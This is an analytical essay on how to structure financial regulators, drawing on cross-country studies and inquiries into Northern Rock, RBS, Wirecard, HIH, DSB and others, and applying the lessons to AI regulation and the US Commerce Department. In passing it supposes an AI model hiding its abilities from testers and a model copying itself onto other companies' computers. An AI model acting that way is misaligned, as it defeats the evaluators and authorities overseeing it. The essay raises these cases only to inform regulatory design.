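Their evidence on consistency is stronger. Where one agency supervised all three sectors, the quality of supervision varied less across sectors, most clearly in everyday practices such as inspection and enforcement. This fits Briault's argument that a single regulator can treat similar firms alike.

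A country can earn high grades without having a safe financial system. Čihák and Podpiera say they would have preferred to measure stability itself. They cite earlier work by Podpiera in which countries with better grades had fewer bad loans, but they leave open whether good supervision caused this. Some grades may also favour merged bodies almost by definition. For example, the standards cover cooperation and information sharing, and a merged body has fewer other agencies to cooperate with.

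Merging did not clearly save staff either. Across 61 countries, the number of supervisory staff grew by an average of 23% between 1996 and 2003. In the 14 countries that merged their supervisors between 1998 and 2002, it grew by 16%, but growth varied so much between countries that the difference means little. The figures also leave out support staff, and some merged bodies had taken on new duties. They are weak evidence that a single AI regulator would save money. Poland's argument is slightly different because it concerns how to use scarce specialists, which headcounts don't measure.

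### Where twin peaks disappears from the data

None of this evidence shows whether a government should separate safety from conduct. Čihák and Podpiera classified a country as merged if one agency handled the prudential supervision of banks, insurers and securities firms, whether or not it also protected consumers. They therefore counted Australia's twin peaks as a merged system. Barth and colleagues, however, counted the same system as having multiple supervisors, because APRA and ASIC both had responsibilities for banks.

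Čihák and Podpiera's results on consistency therefore favour supervising the sectors together, which twin peaks and a fully integrated regulator both do. Their data do not distinguish between those two models. The other country they name as having twin peaks is the Netherlands, and they date its reform to 2004, after most of the assessments had taken place. Eichengreen and Dincer did not classify countries by the number of supervisors.

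Later researchers have had more cases to work with, but even in 2018 only nine jurisdictions had twin peaks. A banking crisis in one more of them would raise the group's crisis rate by 11 percentage points. Nine cases are too few to separate the effect of the structure from those of wealth, the size of the financial sector and the quality of government.

The categories are also becoming harder to apply. Masciandaro and Quintyn (2009), in *Reforming financial supervision and the role of central banks*, judged that a decade of reforms had left supervisory arrangements more diverse than ever. Researchers have to decide whether to group Britain's partial split with Australia's, and that choice could change their results.

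### Whether the central bank supervises

In just under two-thirds of the 55 countries that Barth and colleagues examined, the central bank supervised banks, alone or with others. The main argument for this is that a central bank may have to lend to a failing bank at short notice and should know its condition. The main argument against is that supervision may conflict with the central bank's other job, controlling inflation, because a central bank that worries about weak lenders might hold interest rates too low.

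Statistical studies have reached different results. According to Barth and colleagues, Goodhart and Schoenmaker studied 104 bank failures in 24 countries during the 1980s and found fewer failures where the central bank both set monetary policy and supervised banks. Goodhart and Schoenmaker warned that the fewest failures may not be the best result. A country can avoid failures by rescuing banks that ought to close. Eichengreen and Dincer, with much more data, found more bad loans under central bank supervision, but no link with banking crises. Among merged supervisors, Čihák and Podpiera found no significant difference in quality between those inside and outside a central bank.

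*Central banks as bank supervisors*, a note from SUERF, a European network of finance researchers, cites several older studies that found lower inflation where the central bank did not supervise banks. In 2019, however, Ampudia and colleagues found no clear link between combining monetary policy with bank supervision and either price or financial instability, and their results changed with the method. The note also cites work by Ioannidou, which found that the US Federal Reserve eased its supervision of banks when it tightened monetary policy. That looks like a real conflict between the two mandates, though the evidence comes from a single institution.

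These comparisons are especially difficult when they include poor countries. Eichengreen and Dincer found that low-income countries tend to give supervision to the central bank, which is often one of the few public bodies able to do it. Banks in these countries may have more bad loans for many reasons unrelated to who supervises them.

### Independence and resources

Eichengreen and Dincer counted a supervisor as independent if it was not part of another body, such as the finance ministry or the central bank, and had its own revenue or a guaranteed budget. The EU's AI Office would not count as independent by this definition.

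In the raw data, bad loans came to 3.4% of GDP in countries with independent supervisors and 8.9% in the others. Much of that gap reflects other differences between the two groups of countries. When the researchers matched countries with independent supervisors to others with similar incomes, regulatory quality, legal traditions and past inflation, the gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 1.5 with one matching method and 2.4 with another. Both remaining gaps are statistically significant and large enough to matter for policy.

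Their regressions are less convincing. They seem to put the effect at about 12 percentage points of GDP, which is more than the total bad loans of the average country without an independent supervisor. The method predicts each country's type of supervisor from its legal tradition and the quality of its government, and then relates the prediction to bad loans. It works only if those traits affect bad loans solely through the choice of supervisor. That is hard to believe, since good courts help a bank collect its debts whoever supervises it.

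A supervisor's independence seems to matter apart from whether it sits outside the central bank, because bad loans were also higher where an ordinary government agency did the supervising. Barth and colleagues describe some likely reasons. Governments have pressed supervisors to go easy on weak banks and told banks to lend to favoured industries. Some governments have owned banks that supervisors could not examine properly. But Barth and colleagues found no relation between bank profits and supervisors' independence, which they rated on a three-point scale.

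Banks in countries with independent supervisors also held less capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. In the most closely matched comparison, capital was about 8% of assets, compared with 9.5% elsewhere. Eichengreen and Dincer presume these banks needed less protection because they had fewer bad loans. The lower capital could also mean the banks were less ready for a severe shock.

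The evidence on crises is thin. Over the whole period from 1998 to 2010, the type of supervisor made no detectable difference to whether a country had a banking crisis. When the researchers left out the years after 2006, countries with independent supervisors had fewer crises, but the result was only weakly significant and depended on the years and method they chose. They justify leaving out those years by arguing that the global crisis hit countries with every kind of supervisor, but doing so also removes the hardest test supervisors have faced in decades. They are suitably tentative in concluding that the crisis may have given independent supervision "a bum rap".

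The evidence on resources is weaker still. A guaranteed budget can be too small, and none of the four studies measures whether supervisors had enough money or could pay enough to hire good people. That may be the more important question for an AI regulator, which would compete with frontier developers for staff.

### The crisis of 2008–09

Masciandaro, Vega Pansini and Quintyn reached almost the opposite conclusion about independence. They found that countries with more unified supervision came through the crisis worse, as did countries whose supervisors scored higher on "governance", meaning independence and accountability. The journal version of their study, *The economic crisis* (2013), drew on a database covering 102 countries. The central bank's role made little difference, according to Bocconi University's summary of the research, *Financial Supervision and Central Banking*.

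A simpler count shows the same pattern. VoxEU's *Should Europe reconsider its supervisory governance?* ranks countries by how well they governed their supervisors, and the crisis severely affected 11 of the top 15, including the first five. But only a few of the ranked countries escaped the crisis, so 11 out of 15 may be no worse than average.

Wealth could explain much of the contradiction. Dalla Pellegrina and Masciandaro (2013), in *Good Bye Light Touch?*, note that the crisis study used economic growth in 2008 and 2009 as its outcome, and they cite two other studies in which richer countries suffered more. Rich countries are more likely to have merged their supervisors and tend to score well on governance. In Čihák and Podpiera's data, wealth made merged supervisors look better than they were, but it probably made them look worse in the crisis study.

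The style of regulation is another possible explanation. Across the 102 countries that Dalla Pellegrina and Masciandaro examine, average growth fell from 5.4% a year before the crisis to 1.1% during it, and the countries with the lightest banking rules tended to do worst. A government that believed in light regulation might also have merged its supervisors, as Britain did. The merger could then appear in the statistics to have caused damage that was due to the light rules.

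Supervision was also only one of several influences on how much financial risk a country had built up before the crisis. *What Caused the Global Financial Crisis?* (Merrouche and Nier, 2010) considers it alongside capital inflows from abroad and interest rates that may have been too low. An agency in a country with large capital inflows could therefore look less competent than an equally good agency in a country without them.

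All these countries went through the same crisis, so adding more countries does not provide many separate tests. Researchers have tried more than a hundred possible explanations for why some countries suffered more than others, and some will fit by chance. The results of one crisis may also not hold in the next. Dalla Pellegrina and Masciandaro point out that tight restrictions on banks seemed to protect countries in 2008 but were associated with a higher risk of trouble in earlier crises.

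Doumpos, Gaganis and Pasiouras (2015), in *Central bank independence, financial supervision structure and bank soundness*, wrote that there was still no evidence on whether some supervisory arrangements had done better than others in the financial crisis, and that theory offered reasonable arguments for each.

On balance, independence has the strongest support of the three aspects of structure, mainly because the gap in bad loans remained when comparing similar countries. The crisis results are evidence against the idea that an independent supervisor is enough to keep a financial system safe. They are weaker evidence that independence does harm, because the worst-hit countries had many other things in common.

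### When reform follows a crisis

Governments often reorganise supervision after something has gone wrong, so the new structure arrives just as the banks are starting to recover. This timing can be very misleading, as an invented example shows. Suppose five countries have a banking crisis in year 1 and adopt twin peaks at the start of year 2, while five others have no crisis and keep their old structure. Suppose too that the change of structure has no effect.

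| Bad loans as a share of all loans (invented figures) | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five countries with a crisis, then twin peaks | 16% | 12% | 8% | 4% |
| Five countries with no crisis and the old structure | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% |

Two ways of comparing bad loans lead to wrong conclusions about the reform, even when the arithmetic is correct. A researcher who compares the reforming countries before and after the change will see bad loans fall from 16% to 4% and may credit twin peaks with a 12-point improvement. Another who compares the two groups over years 2 to 4 will find average bad loans of 8% under twin peaks and 4% under the old structure, so twin peaks will seem to double the problem.

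Counting crises is no more reliable, because the result depends on when a researcher records each country's structure. If the researcher uses the structure in year 4, every twin peaks country has had a crisis and no other country has. But all five crises began under the old structure, so using the structure at the start of each crisis attributes none of them to twin peaks.

The example needs a third group, made up of countries that had an equally bad crisis but kept their old structure. If their bad loans also fell from 16% to 4%, the researcher could see that the recovery would have happened anyway. A common remedy is to compare each country only with its own past, which removes permanent differences such as legal tradition, but here that would repeat the first researcher's mistake.

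Čihák and Podpiera mention two systemic banking crises in countries with merged supervisors, Norway and Sweden, but neither is much evidence for or against merging. They date Sweden's crisis to 1990–93 and its merged supervisor to 1991, so the crisis began first. Norway merged its supervisors in 1986, a year before its crisis began, but many of the loans that went bad were probably made before the merger.

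The studies of 2008–09 largely avoid this problem because they use each country's arrangements from before the crisis. Their weakness is that the countries differed in many other ways. Comparisons within one country, such as those between American bank examiners, partly avoid these other differences because the banks share an economy and a legal system.

A fair comparison of countries with and without twin peaks regulation may not be possible yet. To judge Britain's 2013 reform, a researcher would want another country that had a financial centre as large as London and an equally severe crisis, but kept its single regulator.

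## When does one body with several jobs fail?

Comparisons between countries cannot settle whether to split a regulator, but economists have a theory of why an organisation with two jobs may neglect one. We can test it against official inquiries into particular failures, because investigators could read the files and see how officials had spent their time.

### Why effort drifts towards visible results

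*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who divides limited attention among several tasks, such as a teacher whose school pays her according to test scores. Suppose she spends t₁ hours on skills the test covers and t₂ hours on curiosity and creative thinking, which it doesn't cover. In a simple version of the model, she chooses t₁ and t₂ to maximise a₁t₁ + a₂t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂), where a₁ and a₂ are her hourly earnings from each kind of teaching and C is the personal cost of her total effort.

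An extra hour of either kind of teaching is equally hard for the teacher, so she puts all her hours into whichever pays more. If the school cannot measure curiosity, it cannot pay her for encouraging it, and any bonus for test scores leads her to stop encouraging it. The school may do better to pay a fixed salary and rely on her willingness to do some of both. It could also split the work into two jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should put the easily measured tasks in one job, with strong rewards for results, and the rest in another. They also find that only one person should be responsible for each task.

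Regulators seldom earn bonuses for results, so Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999), in *The economics of career concerns, part II*, model officials who work to build a reputation. They find that officials with several missions have weaker incentives than specialised officials, especially when outsiders are unsure which missions the agency is pursuing.

An invented example shows how this could affect a regulator. An agency has ten teams to divide between conduct and safety. In each job, the first team prevents ten units of harm, the second nine, the third eight and so on, because staff tackle the worst problems first. Parliament and the press notice all the harm that the conduct teams prevent but only 30% of what the safety teams prevent, because a disaster that never happened leaves little evidence. If the head of the agency sends each team wherever it will earn the most credit, conduct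 gets eight teams and safety gets two.

| Division of teams | Conduct harm prevented | Safety harm prevented | Total prevented | Total that outsiders notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 conduct, 5 safety | 40 | 40 | 80 | 52 |
| 8 conduct, 2 safety | 52 | 19 | 71 | 57.7 |

The lopsided agency looks more successful and protects the public less, although nobody in it is lazy or corrupt.

Splitting the agency brings the total back to 80 units of harm prevented only if each new regulator gets five teams. A legislature that responds to the same visible results might give the conduct regulator eight, which would leave the public no better off. A law that reserved five teams for safety inside the single agency would work as well as an even split, and it might avoid duplicated administration. If each of two regulators lost one team to that duplication, together they would prevent only 68 units, fewer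 than the lopsided agency. If they lost only one team in total, they would prevent 74, and the split would be worth doing.

A separate safety regulator would still face the same problem in its own work. It can easily count the model tests it has completed, but it's much harder to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities from the testers.

### What the Financial Services Authority paid attention to

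The FSA, Britain's former integrated regulator, is the best-documented test of the theory. Northern Rock, a mortgage bank it supervised, depended heavily on borrowing from financial markets and ran short of cash when those markets seized up in August 2007. According to the Treasury Committee's *Fifth Report* (2008), the BBC reported on the evening of 13 September that the bank had received emergency support from the Bank of England, and customers began queuing to withdraw their money the next day. It was the first run on a British bank since Victorian times.

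About eighteen months before the run, an FSA panel decided that Northern Rock deserved the lightest supervision and lengthened the gap between major reviews from two years to three, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* (2008). The FSA's internal auditors later found that supervisors had not pressed the bank about the weaknesses in its business model and that their managers had not checked their work properly. They also found that too few people worked on the bank and that the FSA had not fully used the information it held about risks.

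None of these failings is unique to an agency with two mandates. Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, accepted that the supervision had been unacceptable but said it was "impossible to judge" whether better supervision would have changed the outcome (Langton, 2008, *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse*). The FSA's board treated the problem as poor execution and reaffirmed its general approach to regulation (Mondo Visione, *UK's Financial Services Authority moves to enhance supervision*).

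The better evidence of neglect comes from the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), into which the government put £45.5 billion when it failed in October 2008. The FSA's *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011) concludes that the bank's supervisors had largely done what their managers expected and that the supervisory approach was at fault. The same team, and sometimes the same person, checked both the bank's soundness and its treatment of customers. The FSA had never given these front-line staff enough skill in assessing capital, liquidity and loan quality.

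The FSA's investigators also counted the topics its board had discussed between January 2006 and July 2007. One of the 61 major topics concerned the soundness of banks, as did one of the 110 items in the chief executive's reports and five of the 229 items reported by the director whose division supervised RBS. Two of those five were about the rival bids by Barclays and RBS for the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, but the discussion did not cover whether the purchase would endanger the buyer. The purchase later played a significant part in RBS's failure. Much of the board's time went to the treatment of customers, including old cases such as the near-collapse of the insurer Equitable Life.

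This closely matches what the multitask theory predicts. Customers who have lost money complain straight away, while a bank with too little capital may hurt nobody until market conditions worsen. The minutes are not a complete record, since non-executive directors remembered informally discussing risks to the banking system, which they had thought manageable, but those discussions hardly make up for only seven agenda items out of 400.

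It is much less clear that this neglect caused the failure. The FSA was applying capital rules that regulators around the world had agreed on and believed in, and politicians wanted light regulation. In 2005 Gordon Brown, then Chancellor, promised "not just a light touch but a limited touch". That year the FSA's chairman reassured Prime Minister Tony Blair that it had only six people on the team supervising HSBC, one of the world's largest banks. A regulator with no conduct work would have applied the same capital rules under the same political pressure.

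The FSA also had a stake in how its own structure was judged. By 2011 the government had decided to replace it, and the FSA's chairman argued in the foreword to the RBS report that a purely prudential regulator would stay focused on the right subject. Two years earlier, the FSA's *The Turner Review* was more cautious. It warned that conduct work could crowd out prudential work in good times, but found no clear relationship between countries' supervisory structures and how they fared in the crisis.

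The FSA's 2009 review also noted an advantage of combining the jobs. Overly aggressive lending can both mistreat borrowers and endanger the bank, and a single team may notice the connection. In the ten-team example, some conduct work would then also prevent safety harm, so the loss from having eight conduct teams would be smaller.

### Three authorities in one bank run

Northern Rock is also evidence against dividing responsibility. Under an agreement dating from 1997, the FSA, the Bank of England and the Treasury shared responsibility for handling banking crises. The FSA supervised Northern Rock, the Bank of England could lend to it, and the Treasury could commit public money.

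The Treasury Committee concluded that the FSA had "systematically failed" in its duty to prevent Northern Rock from endangering the financial system, but it also criticised the three authorities together for lacking clear leadership. They took days rather than hours to finalise and announce the rescue loan, and they had not planned how to announce the government guarantee that eventually stopped the run. The Public Accounts Committee found that the Treasury had known about weaknesses in its crisis arrangements since 2004, as The Independent reported in *MPs attack Treasury's Northern Rock failings over Rock*.

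The authorities also faced a legal difficulty with secret lending. Mervyn King, the governor of the Bank of England, told MPs that he would have preferred to lend to Northern Rock covertly and publish the details later, as the Bank could have done in the 1990s. He said the European Union's Market Abuse Directive prevented this, according to The Independent's *Bank chief defends money market cash injection*. The directive required companies to tell investors promptly about news that could move their share price, but it let them delay in some circumstances, so it did not clearly rule out a secret loan. Haynes, in an article on the case, says the problem arose because lawmakers had not had rescue operations in mind.

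A rule that protects investors thus conflicted with a way of protecting the financial system. Merging prudential and conduct supervision did not prevent this, because the lender was outside the FSA. The loan probably would not have stayed secret for long anyway, since the BBC found out about it before the official announcement.

The Treasury Committee wanted a single authority to handle failing banks, but not the FSA, because it saw value in "creative tension" between regulators. It also opposed dismantling the three-way system. In *Statement by the Financial Secretary to the Treasury*, Hoban later criticised this arrangement for leaving nobody in charge of risks to the whole financial system, and complained that the FSA alone had to regulate everything from the largest banks to some 25,000 small intermediaries.

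Hoban can be right on both counts, because three bodies shared the job of managing a crisis and one of them also had too many other jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom's finding that each task needs one responsible person supports the committee's demand for clear leadership, but it is little help in deciding how many agencies a country should have.

### Wirecard and Germany's integrated regulator

On 22 June 2020 Wirecard, a German payments company, announced that €1.9 billion it had claimed to hold was missing. Germany's integrated financial regulator, BaFin, had enough staff, and those working on different kinds of misconduct were in one organization. Supporters of a merger hope for both of these advantages, among others. Wirecard had still kept reporting money it did not have, despite repeated allegations in the press.

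The European Securities and Markets Authority's *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020) examined how German authorities had supervised Wirecard's accounts. It found that BaFin's accounting team had missed relevant press articles, including some that had sent the share price down sharply, and had learned too late of complaints that should have raised the alarm. A merger puts information within one organisation, but staff still have to pass it to the team that needs it.

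Part of the trouble was that Germany had also split the job of examining companies' accounts between BaFin and the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel. The panel examined accounts first, and BaFin could take over if it had substantial doubts about the panel's work. But BaFin did not ask for, or receive, enough detail to judge that work. Confidentiality rules sometimes stopped the two bodies from exchanging information, and the bodies disagreed about what each could do when they suspected fraud. Neither chose Wirecard's 2015, 2016 or 2017 accounts for examination while those accounts were current.

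ESMA judged that both bodies had adequate resources and skilled staff, so Wirecard is not an example of one mandate taking resources from another. BaFin had a different conflict, because an agency that wants to calm a market may be tempted to treat a company's accusers as the problem. In February 2019 BaFin banned new bets against Wirecard's shares for two months, saying it was protecting confidence in the market. It later filed a criminal complaint that included journalists at the Financial Times, who had reported the allegations. ESMA's review concentrated on accounting supervision and did not assess those decisions.

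In its review, ESMA also questioned BaFin's independence. BaFin reported to the finance ministry often and in detail, sometimes before it acted. ESMA saw no concrete evidence that the ministry had interfered, but thought the reporting gave the ministry a chance to. Some members of BaFin's market abuse team had traded in Wirecard securities. Separating prudential from conduct supervision would not have solved either problem.

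### Promoting an industry while policing it

The FSA's two jobs competed mainly for time and staff, and a larger budget could have helped. But promoting an industry and policing it can require opposite decisions about the same company. A larger budget does not resolve that conflict for an official who must decide whether to approve a reactor that would benefit the industry but whose safety is in doubt.

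Under a 1954 law, the United States Atomic Energy Commission both encouraged private companies to build nuclear power stations and licensed those stations for safety. Critics, including some of the commission's own researchers, doubted that it was strict enough about emergency cooling systems. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission and gave its safety work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which opened in January 1975.

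Four years later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission under John Kemeny found that the new regulator was preoccupied with licensing plants and had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. The regulator had inherited much of its staff and many of its habits from the Atomic Energy Commission, so four years may have been too short a test. But the accident shows that removing a promotional duty does not quickly produce a demanding regulator.

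The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a similar duty to encourage civil aviation. Congress removed it in 1996, a few months after a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida and killed 110 people. The legislators who agreed the final text said they were responding to a public perception of conflict and did not intend to change how the FAA was organised or what it did. The FAA continued to rely on manufacturers' employees for much of its certification work, including on Boeing's 737 MAX. Two of those aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

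The Minerals Management Service, which oversaw American offshore oil, had three main jobs: leasing seabed to oil companies, collecting the government's share of the income and regulating safety. The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 workers and causing a huge oil spill. A month later Interior Secretary Ken Salazar said the service's "three distinct and conflicting missions" had to be divided, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011). By October 2011 one office collected revenue, a second body handled leasing and a third enforced safety rules.

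The year before the explosion, Eric Biber, a law professor at Berkeley, published *Too Many Things to Do* (2009), which applies the multitask theory to American government. It predicts that agencies with several goals will neglect those that are hard to measure and conflict with more measurable ones. The Minerals Management Service seems to fit this account well, since officials could count leases and dollars but not the blowouts that inspectors had prevented.

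Biber does not think splitting agencies is a general solution. If a country wants both oil and safe drilling, someone still has to decide how much of one to give up for the other, and a split only moves that decision elsewhere. He also considers giving a second agency, whose main goal is the neglected one, a formal role in commenting on or checking the first agency's decisions.

*Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2017) challenges the common view that combined missions caused the failures of several regulators. The Cato Institute's review of the book lists its cases as the Minerals Management Service, the US Federal Reserve and Japan's nuclear regulator, which belonged to a ministry that promoted nuclear power. Carrigan argues that it is sometimes better to combine regulation with other work, because the jobs may need the same information. He opens with the dispute about the Federal Reserve,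 whose defenders argued that supervising banks helped it set monetary policy and lend in emergencies.

In the offshore case, Carrigan disputes that conflict between regulation and revenue collection was a large part of the problem. The agency's internal organisation gives his view some support. The revenue programme ran mainly from Colorado and the offshore programme mainly from the Gulf of Mexico, each under its own associate director, so offshore safety inspectors would not have been collecting royalties.

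Carrigan's argument is less convincing as a defence of combining leasing with safety. The offshore programme handled both, so a manager who wanted to keep drilling on schedule could also influence how strictly inspectors worked. The distance between the two programmes also had a limited effect, because both reported to the same director.

Political pressure is a competing explanation for the offshore failure. *Why Agencies Fail*, a commentary on a Middlebury College website, draws on an interview with Chris Oynes, who had run the service's Gulf office. It argues that the service approved permits quickly because members of Congress from the Gulf region expected it to. If so, a new safety bureau would face pressure from the same members, but it would at least have no leasing targets of its own and could not tell them that it was balancing two duties.

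The nuclear and aviation accidents that followed separation make it hard to believe that separation alone is enough. A safety regulator also needs expert staff who do not depend on the industry, and politicians who will tolerate delays. Separation may still have helped, since nobody knows how many accidents would have happened under the old structures.

### The Commerce Department's roles in AI

A government can be a frontier developer's evaluator, rule-maker, enforcer, promoter and customer at once. In the United States, the Commerce Department plays a large part in the first four roles. Its testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, does both technical and promotional work.

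| Role | Who performs it | Source of conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | The Center, under voluntary agreements | Criticism may cost it access to the next model |
| Rule-maker | The Center develops voluntary guidelines; the department's export-control bureau writes binding trade rules | Trade and foreign policy may influence decisions about safety |
| Enforcer | The export-control bureau | Developers may share less with the testers if the results can lead to an order |
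| Promoter | The department's leaders and trade staff, and partly the Center | Bad results can damage American sales |
| Customer | Mainly other departments, including defence | Officials who depend on a model may play down its faults |

**Evaluating and promoting** American AI is the most worrying pair of jobs. When the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, gave the Center its present name in June 2025, he made it the industry's main point of contact in government. He also asked it to help guard American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The next month, President Trump told the Commerce Department to set up a programme to promote exports of American AI. A Center official who finds a serious weakness in an American model therefore has evidence that foreign regulators could use against a company the Center is supposed to defend.

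The Center's evaluations of foreign models raise a related problem. In autumn 2025 it published an unfavourable assessment of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and Lutnick cited the assessment as proof of American leadership. The technical findings may be entirely accurate, but readers can't tell how much they mean without equally full public assessments of American models.

**Evaluating and enforcing.** None of the inquiries into these failures blamed the combination of testing and enforcement. The FSA and the Minerals Management Service both did too little direct checking. The EU's AI Office both tests and enforces, and financial supervisors routinely use what they learn in inspections to demand changes.

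Combining testing with the power to block models makes work harder for testers who rely on goodwill. A developer that can refuse a test may well do so if the results could lead Commerce to block its model, the way the department's export controls blocked Anthropic's in June 2026. Moving the Center out of Commerce, as some proposals to divide it would partly do, would weaken this deterrent, but the Center would still need each developer's permission. A legal right to test would address the problem more directly, wherever the testers worked.

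Most regulators both make rules and enforce them, and the cases give no general reason to stop them. The problem at the Commerce Department is instead that its export powers serve several purposes. If the department restricts a model, outsiders may not know whether it is worried about biological weapons, competition with China or a trade negotiation. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole expect this sort of unclear mission to weaken officials' incentives, because nobody can judge whether they have done their job well.

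Revenue could make the department's purposes even harder to separate. In August 2025 the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their income from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences. That deal covered only chips, but if governments made similar deals with frontier AI developers, an official deciding whether to license a model would also be deciding whether the Treasury got paid. Salazar saw a similar conflict in offshore oil.

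**Buying and regulating.** A ministry that uses a model every day can help a safety regulator, because it may discover faults that a short test misses. A conflict arises when the same official must keep a service running and decide whether its supplier is safe. An official could also threaten a developer with regulatory action to get a better contract. None of these inquiries isolates the effect of buying from a regulated company, so the case for separating buying from regulating rests on general reasoning about incentives. Other departments do most of the buying, so Commerce is already partly separated from it.

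### Which jobs to keep apart

The case for splitting jobs is strongest when the same officials are responsible both for the success of AI companies and for judging whether their models are safe. Those duties can require opposite decisions about the same model, and growth is easier to measure than an avoided disaster. Carrigan's work is a good reason to doubt that combining them always causes failure, but a government loses little by giving export promotion to another body. The Center would then lose its duties to defend the industry and keep its technical work on standards and tests.

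There is also strong evidence against splitting responsibility for an emergency among several authorities with no agreed leader. If a model were copying itself onto other companies' computers, officials should already know which authority can order the developer to shut it down. That authority could be a separate safety regulator or part of an integrated regulator.

Whether one regulator should handle both safety and conduct is a closer question. The FSA's minutes are good evidence that consumer problems can take over an agency's agenda in quiet years, and the same could easily happen at an AI regulator that received thousands of complaints about chatbots and only a few reports of dangerous capabilities. But the minutes come from one agency, in a period when many regulators with other structures also underestimated the danger, so they are not enough to rule out integrated regulators in general.

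A legislature that prefers one body could give its safety division a protected budget, its own chief and a duty to report separately to parliament. Those protections would need to survive years when nothing went wrong and the safety division was an obvious target for a minister seeking savings. Someone outside the agency should also check how its leaders spend their time. The FSA's investigators got their most revealing figures by counting agenda items, and an auditor could have done the same in the summer of 2007, before the run on Northern Rock.

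## What gets lost between two regulators?

When two regulators share oversight, a problem can go unattended because each thinks it belongs to the other. A warning can also go unheeded because it reaches only one regulator, which does not see its importance or does not pass it on. The first failure comes from how the law divides the work, and the second from how officials handle information.

Integrated regulators also lose warnings, as BaFin did with Wirecard, so a warning lost under twin peaks doesn't by itself show that the split was at fault. It helps to ask whether the same officials would have acted differently in a single agency.

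### HIH and the cost of starting again

HIH Insurance, Australia's second-largest general insurer, collapsed in March 2001, less than three years after APRA and ASIC opened. Estimates of its shortfall ran as high as A$5.3 billion. A royal commission under Justice Neville Owen reported in April 2003 that HIH had failed mainly because it had set aside too little money for future claims.

That problem concerned both regulators. An insurer with too little in reserve may be unable to pay its policyholders, which was APRA's responsibility, and its accounts mislead investors, which was ASIC's. But Owen's main criticism of the regulators was about APRA's own work. He found that APRA had missed warning signs and acted slowly, although he did not think it had caused the collapse.

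APRA was still being set up at the time, and many experienced insurance supervisors had not moved from Canberra to Sydney. The government could have lost the same people if it had merged its regulators in 1998 instead. HIH is therefore better evidence about the risks of reorganising regulators than about the risks of splitting them. Any country that staffs a new AI regulator from existing bodies also risks losing experienced people.

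Parliament replaced APRA's board with full-time executives in 2003. It also told APRA to "have regard to the desirability" of cooperating with other agencies, which is a very weak legal duty.

Trio Capital, a smaller Australian case, is a better example of a lost warning. The investment manager collapsed after its funds lost around A$176 million, much of it to fraud. APRA had been asking Trio to prove what its offshore investments were worth, a question that also mattered to ASIC, which oversaw the funds Trio sold to the public. In 2012, a parliamentary committee criticised both regulators for acting slowly and communicating poorly. A single agency might have connected the two lines of inquiry sooner, but only if its pension and investment teams had talked to each other.

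### DSB Bank and the claims nobody added up

DSB Bank, a Dutch lender, sold loans together with expensive insurance policies, and customers often borrowed the premiums as well. The Netherlands already had a twin peaks system, in which the Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM) oversaw how DSB sold its products and the central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), oversaw its financial soundness.

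On 1 October 2009 Pieter Lakeman, who campaigned for aggrieved customers, went on television and urged DSB's depositors to take their money out. They withdrew about €600 million in under two weeks, and a court declared the bank bankrupt on 19 October.

A committee led by the lawyer Michiel Scheltema reported in 2010 that DSB's own management was mainly to blame. It thought DNB should not have given the bank its licence in 2005 while the founder, Dirk Scheringa, dominated the company. It also found that the two supervisors had been too hesitant and had not cooperated closely enough.

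The split is more to blame here than in the HIH case. DSB's sales practices gave customers grounds for compensation, and the bank had to pay any compensation it owed. To judge whether DSB was sound, DNB needed to know how many customers had been badly treated and how much it would cost to compensate them, and the AFM was better placed to know this. A single regulator would at least have held the information about both the bank's finances and its treatment of customers. But the licence was DNB's decision, and a single regulator could have made the same mistake.

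DNB responded with a plan to make its supervisors more forceful and set up a department to deal with troubled firms. Those changes address hesitation inside one regulator, which suggests DNB didn't see the boundary with the AFM as its main problem.

### What Hayne kept and what he changed

Kenneth Hayne, a retired judge of Australia's High Court, led a royal commission into misconduct by banks, insurers and pension funds. It heard that firms had charged customers for financial advice they never received, and in some cases had kept charging customers after they died. His final report of February 2019 recommended keeping the twin peaks model.

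Pension funds were the clearest case of a gap between the two regulators. The law required the trustees who ran the funds to act in members' best interests. This was largely a conduct duty, but its main enforcer was APRA, which preferred to correct trustees in private and rarely took them to court. ASIC was more used to litigation but had narrower powers over trustees.

The split did contribute to this failure, because it gave the prudential regulator a conduct duty. Redrawing the boundary was enough to fix the problem, and since January 2021 ASIC has had wider powers to protect fund members. An AI law could make the same mistake by giving a safety regulator sole charge of what developers tell business customers about a model's faults. Staff who work mainly on risks such as biological weapons may never sue a developer over a misleading manual.

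Hayne also addressed warnings that one regulator doesn't pass on to the other. The law already allowed APRA and ASIC to share information, and he wanted it to require them to do so. Each regulator would have to cooperate with the other, share as much information as practicable, and notify the other whenever it believed a firm might have broken a rule the other enforced. Parliament enacted a version of this duty in December 2020.

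### Five ways to keep two regulators in touch

**An information gateway** comes first, because without one the other remedies may be illegal. Financial supervisors hold confidential information under laws that make disclosure a crime. In Britain, unauthorised disclosure can bring up to two years in prison. A gateway is an exception to that ban. The PRA and the FCA have one that lets them pass each other what they need to do their jobs, and APRA and ASIC have similar exceptions. But a gateway permits sharing without requiring it. Officials have good reason to stay silent when they could go to prison for sharing too much and face no penalty for sharing too little.

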